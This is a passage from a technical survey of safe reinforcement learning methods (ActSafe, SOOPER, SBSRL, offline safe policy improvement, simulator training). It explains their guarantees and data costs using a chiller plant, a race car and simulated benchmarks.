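This guarantee is stricter than a CMDP budget because it requires the system, with probability at least 1−δ, to stay within the permitted states throughout its operation. Koller and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets because they allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. The plant that overheats for fifty minutes every tenth day is a mild example. Their own method needs a precise description of the permitted states and a fresh optimization at every step. As and colleagues consider this kind of planning too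 computationally demanding to run in real time and point out that it does not guarantee reaching the best policy. The computing time matters for a car that must decide 60 times a second but would hardly matter for a chiller plant that decides every five minutes.

### Whole episodes as queries

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, chooses a policy at the start of each episode, runs it to the end and learns from every step. The system therefore needs a reset only between episodes, as in ordinary online learning.

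The algorithm keeps a set of policies that it regards as safe, beginning with the starting policies. A new policy π joins the set if some existing member π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D is an upper bound on the cost added by the difference between the two policies' actions. If P is 4.2 warm minutes for a known policy and D is 0.5 for a small change in its settings, the changed policy has an expected cost of at most 4.7 warm minutes and may join the safe set.

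ActSafe explores first, ignoring the reward and running whichever safe policy would pass through the most uncertain states and actions. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximizes the reward within the safe set.

The first stage exists because a greedy learner can get stuck. At the plant, the model may predict that 7.3 °C saves almost nothing while another safe setting saves a little more. A greedy learner then never runs the plant at 7.3 °C, so it never gets the data needed to certify the safety of 8.0 °C, where the real savings are. Ordinary optimism about untried actions doesn't solve this, because it is directed at actions the learner may already take. Here the learner has to measure a setting with little predicted savings before it may try a better one.

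As and colleagues prove that the learner stays safe throughout and finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. To their knowledge, no earlier model-based method had both guarantees for continuous states and actions. However, the proof guarantees good reward only for the final policy, not during learning. At one episode a day, a plant could run inefficiently for weeks while the learner explores settings unrelated to saving power, and someone has to decide in advance how many weeks to allow.

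### Earning reward while exploring

Two algorithms from 2026 remove the separate exploration stage. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented in January, lets a new policy run on the real system for as long as the starting policy could still rescue the episode. At each step t, the new policy may take its action a in state s if

c_{<t} + γ^t Q(s, a) < d

The first term is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the starting policy. It is the cost that the learned model predicts plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way. When the sum of the two terms reaches d, the agent switches to the starting policy for the rest of the episode.

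With a budget of five warm minutes, no discounting and invented figures, three decisions at the plant might look like this:

| Time of decision | Warm minutes so far | Predicted remainder | Surcharge | Total | Policy in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, first week | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 | New |
| 14:00, first week | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 | Starting |
| 14:00, tenth week | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | New |

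With high probability, the rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget, because the new policy acts only when a later handover to the starting policy would still meet that budget. The rule is also less restrictive than judging a whole policy in advance, because the new policy can enter states that the starting policy would avoid and loses control only in episodes where costs build up.

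The uncertainty penalty avoids an intractable search for the worst plausible model, but it is crude. The proof multiplies the model's standard deviation by a factor that includes γ/(1−γ) and grows with the number of state variables. With γ = 0.99 and seven state variables, that part of the factor alone is about 360. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat the factor as an adjustable setting. Raising it made a simulated cart-pole system satisfy its constraint more consistently, while lowering it increased the reward.

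Between episodes, the new policy trains inside the learned model. Each simulated run ends where the starting policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the starting policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's first stage. On the real system (or the simulator standing in for it), handovers became rarer as training went on. Without the early endings, the new policy received no signal that it was relying on the starting policy, and it failed to reach the best safe performance.

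SOOPER's guarantee on reward covers the whole learning period. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy within the budget, added up over all N episodes, and Wendl and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the information gain over about N ln N steps. If Γ grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Most of the exponent 7/2 comes from the handovers, since the learner loses reward whenever an exaggerated forecast ends a run that was in fact safe.

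The formula doesn't predict how long this takes in practice. Even if Γ were ln N, the average loss, ignoring constants, would rise until about episode 1,100 and fall below 1 only after about two billion episodes. The proof also assumes that the starting policy is at least as safe as the best policy in every state. If that assumption fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the starting policy can still take over safely, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

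Vignola and colleagues, from the same laboratory at ETH Zurich, object that such surcharges make a learner too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL (May 2026), draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning begins. Each is a possible version of the real system. A policy may run only if it satisfies a slightly reduced budget in every one:

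J_c(π, f_i) ≤ d − Δ for i = 1, …, M

With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system, and the reduction Δ covers the remaining difference. After each episode, the algorithm trims the draws to keep them inside the current confidence band.

Draws take computing time but don't use the real system. Even so, the formula for how many are enough can give impractically large numbers. With B = 2, 95% confidence and an invented but moderate value of 3 for the term that describes how hard it is to hit the target function, it gives about 66,000 draws for two state variables and about 5 × 10^15 for seven. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large. They used 30 draws in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five models in those with neural networks.

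SBSRL chooses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward among those that encounter a minimum amount of model uncertainty along their paths. If the greedy policy, meaning the safe policy with the highest predicted reward overall, already meets that minimum, SBSRL uses it. Otherwise, it uses the best safe policy that does. Once no safe policy can meet the minimum, the model is accurate for all of them, so SBSRL stops exploring and returns the greedy policy.

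This stopping rule leads to a bound on the number of episodes n. The algorithm stops, with a policy within ε of the best one it can reach, by the time

n ≥ C Γ³ / ε²

where Γ is the information gain over all steps in n episodes, and C depends on the horizon, the number of state variables and the size of the rewards and costs, among other things. Neither S nor A appears. For the ten-minute runs in the earlier example, with ε = 0.5, C set to 1 and Γ equal to the natural logarithm of the number of steps, the bound gives about 5,000 episodes, or 35 days. If Γ is ten times as large, it gives about 30 million episodes, or 565 years. The relaxed bound of Vaswani and colleagues gave 2 million queries for the small plant whatever the plant was like. Here everything depends on how smooth the system is, and C could add a large factor of its own.

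The learner can reach only policies connected to the starting ones by an unbroken path of safe policies, so it may miss the best safe policy. Suppose a compressor vibrates dangerously between 60% and 70% of full speed and runs most efficiently at 80%. A learner that starts at 50% and can change the speed only gradually will stop near 60%, whereas an engineer who knows the machine would skip the dangerous range and go straight to 80%.

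### What the simulated tests found

Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with ActSafe on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without spinning too fast. They repeated each run with five random seeds. One version of ActSafe explored for three episodes before turning to the task, and another for five. SBSRL reached the best reward sooner than both because it worked on the task from the beginning. Its exploration requirement made little difference in the first episode because the greedy policy was already informative enough. Even the slower version of ActSafe spent only five episodes on pure exploration, which suggests how far the bounds are from practice on small, smooth problems.

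The same experiments tested whether the worst-case check is necessary. When the learner applied the budget only to the model's average prediction, it broke the constraint on both the pendulum and a cart that swings up a pole. With 30 sampled models, it stayed within the budget in every episode on both tasks.

The main experiments drew a new random value for every simulated transition, which is faster but which the proof does not cover. Vignola's team also ran the sampling method from the proof and got similar rewards with no violations. They set the exploration threshold by hand instead of using its theoretical value, which is difficult to estimate.

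Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from three benchmarks, again with five seeds. They trained each starting policy in a simulator with different physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then let it learn in the version that stood in for reality. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and with two standard CMDP algorithms that don't guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as every competitor that also stayed within the budget. It coped with random disturbances of up to 0.25 on actions that range from −1 to 1. On the cart task, it also worked from small greyscale camera images.

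The costs are averages, by default over 128 runs, so a single run could exceed the budget, as a CMDP constraint allows.

Wendl and colleagues also tested how much the starting policy speeds up learning. They took a policy for steering a simulated robot to a target, then halved the target's radius to make it harder to find. A learner that used the old policy only for rescue and trained its new policy from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes. Another learner started from the old policy but used simple braking for rescue. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than the full method. A good starting policy therefore reduces the number of queries as well as the risk, because it already steers roughly toward the reward.

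### The race car

Both teams also ran their algorithms on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the steering and in the cameras that track its position. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a fast crash counted much more than a light touch.

Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER a starting policy from a physics simulator. Across five seeds, SOOPER eventually earned about twice that policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

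They then repeated the experiment with a starting policy learned from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. They describe this as roughly ten minutes of data, but 25,000 steps at 60 Hz is about seven minutes. SOOPER again improved on its starting policy and kept to the budget in five seeds. The recordings came from driving the car with the simulator-trained policy from the first experiment, so the second experiment still depended on the simulator for its safety.

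Vignola and colleagues also began with 25,000 real steps from a safe but mediocre policy, followed by 75 episodes of learning on the car, with three seeds. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and kept the average cost within the budget. A version that applied the budget only to the average forecast had higher costs during training. If an episode lasts ten seconds, 75 of them take about 13 minutes, and somebody also has to return the car to the start each time.

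Compared with millions of queries, this result is remarkable, and it is the best evidence that exploring outward can work on hardware. But its relevance to safety-critical use is limited, because Vignola's budget of 15 units of energy was chosen to allow light contact with the tyres. Few patients or turbines would tolerate the equivalent of a car repeatedly brushing a tyre.

The guarantees do not apply to the car either. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, and SBSRL's model of the car had 45 inputs because the controller needs recent measurements and commands to compensate for delays. Both teams therefore replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and used the disagreement between the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues state that this version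 is a heuristic and that their theorems do not cover it. The check can pass when all five networks are wrong in the same way, because their predictions still agree.

Independent confirmation would help, because Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored all five papers in this line, from 2017 to 2026. The SBSRL team also followed SOOPER's set-up for the car, and in that test they compared SBSRL only with a weakened version of itself.

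### Who paid for the starting policy?

In one of SOOPER's benchmarks, a simulated robot steers to a goal past hazards, and Wendl and colleagues learned its starting policy from a much larger dataset of 2 million recorded transitions. That equals the relaxed bound for the small plant, and collecting that many at the chiller controller's 300 samples a day would take 18 years. The learning curves begin after this training, so an owner who reads only the curves will underestimate how much data the method needed.

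The researchers say that what is needed to build a safe starting policy often exists already. Wendl and colleagues describe starting policies that come from scarce recorded data or an imperfect simulator, and As and colleagues also mention simulators and recorded demonstrations. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested designing a controller from a simple physical model, since most such models are accurate near the target. All of them, like Huang and colleagues, consider some prior knowledge unavoidable.

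This answer is mostly right for a cooling plant that has run for years under an accepted controller. The owner already has the records, and the old controller can serve as the starting policy. The race car also shows that a few minutes of data may be enough when the task is small and the preparation was done in a simulator. The answer is weaker for a new plant or a patient with a rare disease, because somebody must still collect the first data under a policy that no data support.

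All three of the recent algorithms learn in episodes, so they also need resets. Both 2026 teams name learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem. A day at the cooling plant ends naturally, but the next day starts with the temperatures and wear left by the previous one. If an experiment has fouled a heat exchanger, the next episode starts from a state that the safety calculation may not have covered.

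## Learning from existing records

An owner who has a safe starting policy usually has records of it in use. Hospitals keep charts of treatments and outcomes, plants log sensor readings and commands, and vehicle fleets store driving data. Offline learning uses only such records, so n in the earlier cost formula is zero until someone deploys the new policy. The people and controllers behind the records followed accepted practice, so there is some reason to think a policy that stays close to theirs is safe. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, add that there is often little alternative to offline learning for industrial systems such as gas turbines, because exploring on them may be unsafe and a simulator may not exist.

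The owner wants to know what would happen under the new policy, but the records were collected under the old one.

### Judging a policy that has never run

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's performance from records of a different policy. The standard method, importance weighting, averages the recorded results but gives more weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often:

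estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i G_i, where w_i = Π π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Here n is the number of records, G_i is the total reward in record i, π is the new policy and π_b is the policy that produced the records. The product runs over all steps of the record. The probabilities of the chiller's responses cancel because it responds to a given command in the same way under both policies. The method therefore needs no model of the plant, and it can estimate cost in the same way as reward.

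Importance sampling can become unreliable on long records because it weights each record by a product of probability ratios, one per step. Suppose each record has 20 steps, the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the policy that produced the records takes that action half the time. On average, only one record in 2^20, or about a million, matches the new policy throughout. That record gets a weight of about a million, and the others get zero. The estimate is correct on average, but with 10,000 records there is a 99% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. If one matches, the estimate is about 105 times that record's reward.

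For a safety decision, the owner needs a figure that the true performance is unlikely to fall below. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and W is the largest possible weight, a simple version is

lower bound = estimate − W √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

which holds with probability at least 1−δ. In the example, bringing the subtracted margin down to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 165 trillion records. A sharper bound that uses the variance of the weights needs about 650 million. If the two policies agree in 95% of steps instead of half, W falls to 2.8 and even the simple bound needs only about 1,200 records. So the method can certify small changes over short episodes. For the cooling plant's 1,440-step day, 95% agreement still leaves only one day in 10^32 as a match.

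*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that learns a policy from existing records. The user chooses a minimum performance and a value of δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls short of the minimum with probability at most δ. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes a method that needs fewer records but replaces this strict guarantee with an approximate lower bound on performance. The method fits models of the system to resampled versions of the records and uses the spread of their predictions to set the bound, which can be wrong if all the models share an error.

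### Changing only what the records cover well

*Safe policy improvement* aims for a new policy that is, with high probability, at least nearly as good as the recorded one. *Baseline bootstrapping*, a method by Laroche and colleagues, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If the count is at or below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the recorded policy. Among the other actions, it may choose whichever the model predicts to be best.

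Suppose that, in a given state, the plant's operators chose 7.0 °C in 90% of cases, 7.3 °C in 8% and 8.0 °C in 2%, and only 8.0 °C was chosen too few times to meet the threshold. The new policy must still choose 8.0 °C in 2% of cases but can divide the other 98% between 7.0 °C and 7.3 °C in any proportion. A variant also allows it to choose 8.0 °C less often. Scholl and colleagues note that this variant did better in tests but has no guarantee.

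For the original rule, the new policy's expected total falls below the recorded policy's by at most

ξ = (4V/(1−γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ))

with probability at least 1−δ, where V is the largest possible expected total. The factors 1/√N and 1/(1−γ) arise as in the earlier bounds, and the term 2^S is there because the proof has to control the error for every possible set of next states at once. An owner who can tolerate a loss of ξ solves the formula for the threshold:

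N = 32V² ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / (ξ²(1−γ)²)

Scholl and colleagues calculated this threshold for a small simulated problem in which a boat earns more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. The problem has 25 positions and five actions, with γ = 0.95, V = 20 and ξ = 8. They report a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair. That figure matches δ = 0.95, but they were aiming for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), for which the formula gives about 2.07 million. When they tuned the threshold for performance, the best value was 7.

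The theory therefore requires roughly 300,000 times as much data per pair as the method uses in practice. Even if the records covered all 125 pairs evenly, they would need 258 million steps, or about 490 years at one step a minute. The resulting guarantee would also be weak, because a loss of 8 from the recorded policy's score of 29.5 would permit a score of 21.5. Choosing actions at random scores 20.7, and the best policy scores 43.1.

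Scholl and colleagues left this method out of their test of guarantees because it would have returned the recorded policy unchanged, and tested two others. They ran each test 10,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs. One method limits the total change to the policy. With a million steps of data, it guaranteed 21.5 and scored 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper error formula. The other, DUIPI, estimates the variance of its own predictions. It guaranteed 37.6 and scored 38.0, but its guarantee rests on approximations, including a normal distribution and uncorrelated errors. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI did little more than remove the random actions from the recorded policy. It made a large improvement only at 500,000 steps, which is almost a year of data at one decision per minute, for a problem with 25 states.

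The researchers deliberately made their simulated boatman act at random some of the time, because a policy that always responds to a state in the same way leaves data on only one action per state. Many plant controllers are deterministic, and few owners would have let them act at random for the sake of future analysis.

Published guarantees can also be wrong. The safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, an earlier family of methods, was repeated in two later works. It assumed that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues found a counterexample. If a state leads to two others with equal probability, and neither can be reached any other way, each has about half as much data as the first state. Its uncertainty is therefore about 1.41 times as large, but the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05 when γ = 0.95.

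### A certificate for the training data

Other offline methods learn directly from a safety cost recorded at every step. Many real logs have no such column, and writing a formula for it can be hard. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask for much less. Someone compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one, and then judges for 200 whole episodes whether each went over the safety budget. The method has four steps:

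1. **Learn a score.** A group of neural networks learns from the comparisons to give safer states higher values.
2. **Rank the records.** Each episode receives the average value of its states.
3. **Choose a cut-off.** Starting with the top 15% of episodes, a statistical test checks whether the selection is clean enough. If it passes, the test moves on to a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure.
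4. **Imitate.** A policy learns to copy the actions in the selected episodes.

In the main experiments, a selection was clean enough if at most 25% of its episodes were over budget. The top 15% contains about 30 of the 200 judged episodes, and it passes if no more than about four of them are unsafe. If even the top 15% fails, the method issues no certificate and imitates a cautious selection instead.

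The method keeps or drops whole episodes because safe behaviour often takes many steps. Suppose 20% of the records are safe throughout, and each step in the rest is safe with probability 0.7, so 76% of all steps are safe. A policy that imitates the average step completes 20 steps safely 0.4% of the time, whereas one that copies only the fully safe episodes can do so every time.

The certificate is available before any policy runs, but it covers only the training data. The chance that the method issues a certificate and the selection is too unsafe is at most 10%, but once a certificate exists, the chance that it is wrong can be much higher. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw of 200 episodes 2,000 times for each trained score. On the PointGoal1 task, 65% of draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On Ant, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of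 those certificates were wrong. An owner therefore has reason to distrust a certificate when draws from the records would rarely lead to one. The method estimates that rate from the same 200 judgements.

They tested the method on 15 simulated tasks. In five, a robot runs or swims under a speed limit, and in the other ten it moves around a space with restricted areas. The table gives upper limits, at 90% confidence, on the probability that an episode goes over budget, and the observed rates were lower.

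| Task | Imitating all records | Imitating the selection | Mean cost / budget | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44.9% | 6.0% | 3 / 20 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 13.8% | 2.6% | 1 / 20 | Yes |
| Ant | 100% | 0.5% | 1 / 20 | No |
| Hopper | 96.1% | 4.5% | 3 / 20 | No |
| Swimmer | 81.5% | 42.7% | 59 / 20 | No |
| CarGoal1 | 40.8% | 11.7% | 8 / 25 | Yes |
| CarGoal2 | 51.9% | 26.2% | 19 / 25 | No |
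| PointGoal1 | 63.7% | 17.5% | 9 / 25 | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 86.0% | 31.8% | 21 / 25 | No |
| PointButton1 | 58.8% | 16.6% | 14 / 25 | No |
| PointButton2 | 74.2% | 37.5% | 28 / 25 | No |
| CarButton1 | 47.9% | 20.6% | 15 / 25 | No |
| CarButton2 | 42.8% | 24.8% | 19 / 25 | No |
| PointCircle1 | 99.9% | 28.9% | 18 / 25 | No |
| PointCircle2 | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87 / 25 | No |

After selection, the mean cost was within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, although only four were certified. Imitating the episodes that were truly within budget, which requires a judgement on every record, also succeeded on 12. Three established methods that use a cost at every step succeeded on five, four and two tasks. When Haroon and Fleming retrained the best of these three on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs, including those on two tasks where it had exceeded the budget by nearly half when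 trained on the full records.

However, the certificate is a poor guide to the policy's safety. Ant has the lowest limit in the table and no certificate, partly because the test counts an episode just over budget as fully unsafe. In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's mean cost was almost three times the budget. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even a policy trained only on safe episodes exceeded the budget, since small errors in imitation can lead it into situations that the records don't cover. Haroon and Fleming had to run the finished policies to find this out, which would require new queries on a real system.

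They also generated all the comparisons and judgements from the benchmark's own cost function, so the method has not yet been tested with human judges. Three other methods from 2026, PReSa, OSIL and PREFINE, also learn safety from comparisons or partial labels, but according to Haroon and Fleming, none of them has a statistical guarantee.

### What accepted practice leaves out

Records of accepted practice rarely contain safety violations, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned. They also lack novel actions. If the operators have always used 7.0 °C, the log has no data on what happens at 8.0 °C.

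In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) train a learner that uses recorded demonstrations to work out which states are safe and then continues learning in a simulator. They state that the data must include episodes that reach the goal and episodes that deliberately break the constraints, because otherwise the learner can't tell where the safe region ends. The learner never learned to steer a dot around a block with fewer than 125 demonstrations, and it failed to get through a narrow passage with fewer than 50. After each failed attempt, it judged more states to be unsafe, until it hardly left the starting point. Discarding recent batches of failures cut the requirement for the block task to 25 demonstrations. But to record the constraint-breaking episodes on the cooling plant, someone would still have to overheat the water on purpose,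 and a hospital can't do the equivalent.

The usual approach is to be pessimistic about actions with little data, because a learner doesn't need to know how dangerous an unrecorded action is if it never takes it. Some methods subtract a penalty such as κ/√N from the reward of an action seen N times, where κ sets the degree of caution. Others, such as baseline bootstrapping, restrict the policy directly. In tests by Scholl and colleagues, several pessimistic methods beat ordinary learning even on average reward, because ordinary learning overestimates actions that had lucky results in a handful of trials. Penalties tended to give a higher average reward, while restrictions did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. DUIPI, a penalty method, sometimes chose actions with no data at all until the researchers blocked it.

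This reply works for safety, but it reduces performance. With Haroon and Fleming's method, the reward was 18% lower than with imitation of all records on HalfCheetah, and 59% lower on PointGoal1. In an additional test with a simulated drone, the cost fell to zero but the reward fell from 383 to 42, and the certification procedure does not detect such a collapse. A method with full cost labels reached a reward of about 400 on the same records and stayed within budget, so the records contained enough information for a policy that was both safe and useful.

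The benchmark may also make offline learning look more effective than it would be in practice. Only 9% to 52% of the episodes in its main collections are safe, so the learner has many violations to learn from. A well-run plant might have a violation on one day in a hundred, so a certificate that at most 25% of the selected days are unsafe would be useless there, and the clips would contain few violations to compare.

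### Adding a few new measurements

A compromise is to keep the records and collect a small amount of new data where it is most informative. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, study this for evaluation. An owner has a candidate policy π, perhaps learned from logs, and wants to estimate its reward accurately before adopting it. The policy that collects the data need not be π, but it must be safe compared with a default policy π_0 that is already in use:

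Σ V_c(b_j) ≥ (1−α) k V_c(π_0) for every k

The sum runs over the first k episodes, b_j is the policy used in episode j, and V_c is an expected safety score, where higher is safer. With α = 0.1, the running total must never fall below 90% of what the default would have achieved. As with the sums in earlier sections, high scores in some episodes can offset low scores in others.

Without the safety constraint, the most informative way to sample is to take each action in proportion to

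π(a|s) √(σ²(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) M²(s′))

where σ² is the variance of the action's immediate reward, P is the probability of each next state s′, and M measures how much uncertainty comes later. The rule favours actions that the candidate policy takes often and whose results vary a lot. Suppose there is only one state, and π takes each of two actions half the time. If their rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the rule takes the variable action in 91% of trials. It then needs about 40% fewer trials than simply running π would for the same accuracy.

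SaVeR starts without the variances, so it estimates them as it runs. Before each episode, it cautiously estimates how far the running total is above the required level. If the total may be below that level, it runs the default policy. Otherwise, it explores broadly in the early episodes and follows the sampling rule after that.

The squared error of SaVeR's estimate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of steps collected, the same rate as running the candidate policy directly. Its excess error over an ideal safe method that knows the variances from the start falls faster, as n^(−3/2). Quadrupling the data therefore cuts this excess to an eighth and the total error to a quarter. SaVeR thus saves a fraction of the measurements, but its analysis assumes that the owner already knows all the transition probabilities, which are a large part of what the owner of a real plant doesn't know. In tests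 on a film-ratings dataset and three small simulated problems, SaVeR had a lower error than running the candidate policy and switching to the default whenever safety required it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that safe data collection sometimes can't come close to the unconstrained ideal. In their example, the default action has a safety score of 0.5, another has 0.5 + α and an unsafe one has 0. The unsafe action's reward varies by far the most, so if the candidate policy takes all three actions equally often, the ideal is to use the unsafe one in about 89% of trials. With α = 0.1, the constraint allows at most 25%, even if all the remaining trials use the safest action.

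## Practising in a simulator or a learned model

An engineer can overheat a simulated plant a thousand times in an afternoon and record what happens each time. Records of safe operation at the real plant contain almost no such data. Simulated failures hurt nobody, so the p × h term drops out of the earlier cost formula, leaving only computing time. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on up to 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. The strict guarantee for the small plant also took 200 million queries, which would take 380 years at one a minute.

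The owner can build the practice system in two ways. For an *engineered simulator*, people write down the physics, such as how heat flows and how a motor responds, and set the parameters from data sheets or measurements. For a *learned model*, a program fits a Gaussian process or a neural network to records of the real system. This doesn't require writing down the physics, but somebody has to collect the records.

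### Training on predicted data

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, developed an early method of the learned kind, called SafePen. It fits a Gaussian process to the data so far and improves the policy entirely inside that model, by maximizing

R + ξQ

where R is the predicted reward, Q is the predicted probability that the system stays in safe states for the whole episode, and ξ is the weight on safety. Q is a product with one factor per step. If each of 48 steps is safe with probability 0.998, Q is 0.91. At 0.997 per step, it is only 0.87. If the user requires a Q of at least 0.9, SafePen refuses to run the 0.87 policy on the real system, raises ξ and goes back to the model. After each real run, it refits the model, and it lowers ξ if the policy was safer than necessary.

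In one test, the controller had to warm one of two rooms with a shared air supply from 15 °C to 20 °C without pushing the other above 20.5 °C. SafePen started with 72 hours of data, measured every 15 minutes, and then ran five 12-hour episodes, for a total of 528 measurements over five and a half days. It never broke the limit in ten repetitions, whereas a version that ignored the limit broke it in an average of 4.5 of the five episodes and kept the rooms no closer to the target.

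This is very little data, but the "real" building was a simulator. The safety check also couldn't protect the first 72 hours, because there was no model yet. In another simulated test, with two cars approaching a junction, SafePen caused 30 collisions in 526 runs. That is within the 10% risk per run that Polymenakos and colleagues had allowed, but it would be unacceptable with real cars.

Later methods replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, train the policy mostly on *synthetic rollouts*, which are short sequences of predicted states. Their algorithm, SMBPO, repeats these steps:

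1. **Collect.** Run the current policy on the real system and record what happens.
2. **Fit.** Train every network in the ensemble on all the records, and refit them after every 250 real steps.
3. **Roll out.** Pick a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, and let a randomly chosen network predict the next state. Continue for ten steps.
4. **Train.** Improve the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% synthetic data.

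At the chiller controller's 300 samples a day, the refit would happen about once a day, and the policy would practise overnight.

SMBPO also has to deal with states that are not violations yet but make one inevitable, such as a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake. Thomas and colleagues assume that the violation then follows within H steps. In the model, a run that reaches a violation stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. They prove that every unsafe action scores worse than every safe one if

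C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if accidents follow within ten steps, and about 23,000 if they can take a thousand, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. The method therefore suits a car better than a chiller that fouls over a whole season.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or better than those of model-free methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. It still had violations, and it collected its first data with a random policy, which few owners would allow on a real machine. The proof also assumes that training uses the worst prediction in the ensemble, but Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction in their experiments because the worst case made the learner too cautious to explore. SOOPER,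 which explores outward from a safe starting policy, also trains its new policy in a learned model.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) describes a method that concentrates practice on failures that have already happened. The method builds a model by grouping the recorded states into boxes, marking the unsafe ones, and estimating how often each action leads from one box to another. A program called a model checker then tests whether the probability of reaching an unsafe box is above a set limit. If it is, the program finds the smallest part of the model that shows the limit is exceeded, called a *counterexample*. The learner practises in a small simulation of that part, with a penalty for each failure, and then returns to the real system.

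In preliminary experiments, this method reduced violations by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard algorithms and by 29.1% compared with earlier methods of the same type. However, the learner has to visit an unsafe state before it can practise avoiding it, which is acceptable if the visit causes a few minutes of warm water but not if it ruins a compressor.

### How a small error grows

SMBPO's rollouts stop after ten steps because each prediction becomes the input for the next one. A small error can take the rollout into a state where the model has less data, so the next error is larger. Even if the errors stay the same small size at every step, the model can badly underestimate the cost of a long rollout.

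Suppose a valve in the real plant sticks with probability 1 in 10,000 per minute, after which the water stays too warm until the run ends. The model's data contain no stuck valve, so it predicts no warm minutes at all. Its predictions for the next minute are almost perfect, but it misses the following cost:

| Length of run | Expected warm minutes that the model misses |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.006 |
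| 144 minutes | 1 |
| 1,440 minutes (one day) | 99 |

A run ten times as long has nearly a hundred times the error, because the valve has ten times as many chances to stick and, on average, ten times as many minutes remain when it does. The owner's limit was five warm minutes a day. The gap in the data is also quite likely, since 10,000 minutes of records have a 37% chance of containing no stuck valve.

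The *simulation lemma* gives the general rule. If the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

|real cost − predicted cost| ≤ γε / (1−γ)²

As in the query bounds, one factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps at which an error can occur, and the other counts the steps it can affect. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 1 for γ = 0.99 and about 100 for γ = 0.999.

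As and colleagues prove a version that takes the size of each error into account:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γLD / (1−γ)

D is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, and L measures how sharply the future cost changes with the state. An error of 0.1 °C therefore adds much less than an error caused by a stuck valve. D covers only the states the policy visits in the simulator, so a simulator can be useless for most of the plant's possible states and still be good enough for one cautious policy.

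### Varying the simulator

Engineers rarely know every parameter of a machine exactly. With *domain randomization*, they train one policy on many versions of the simulator, each with a different mass, friction or motor strength, and hope that the real machine resembles one of them. This is the de facto standard for moving policies from simulators to robots, according to As and colleagues, but it does not guarantee safety. The policy has to meet the budget only on average across the versions, so low costs in one can offset high costs in another.

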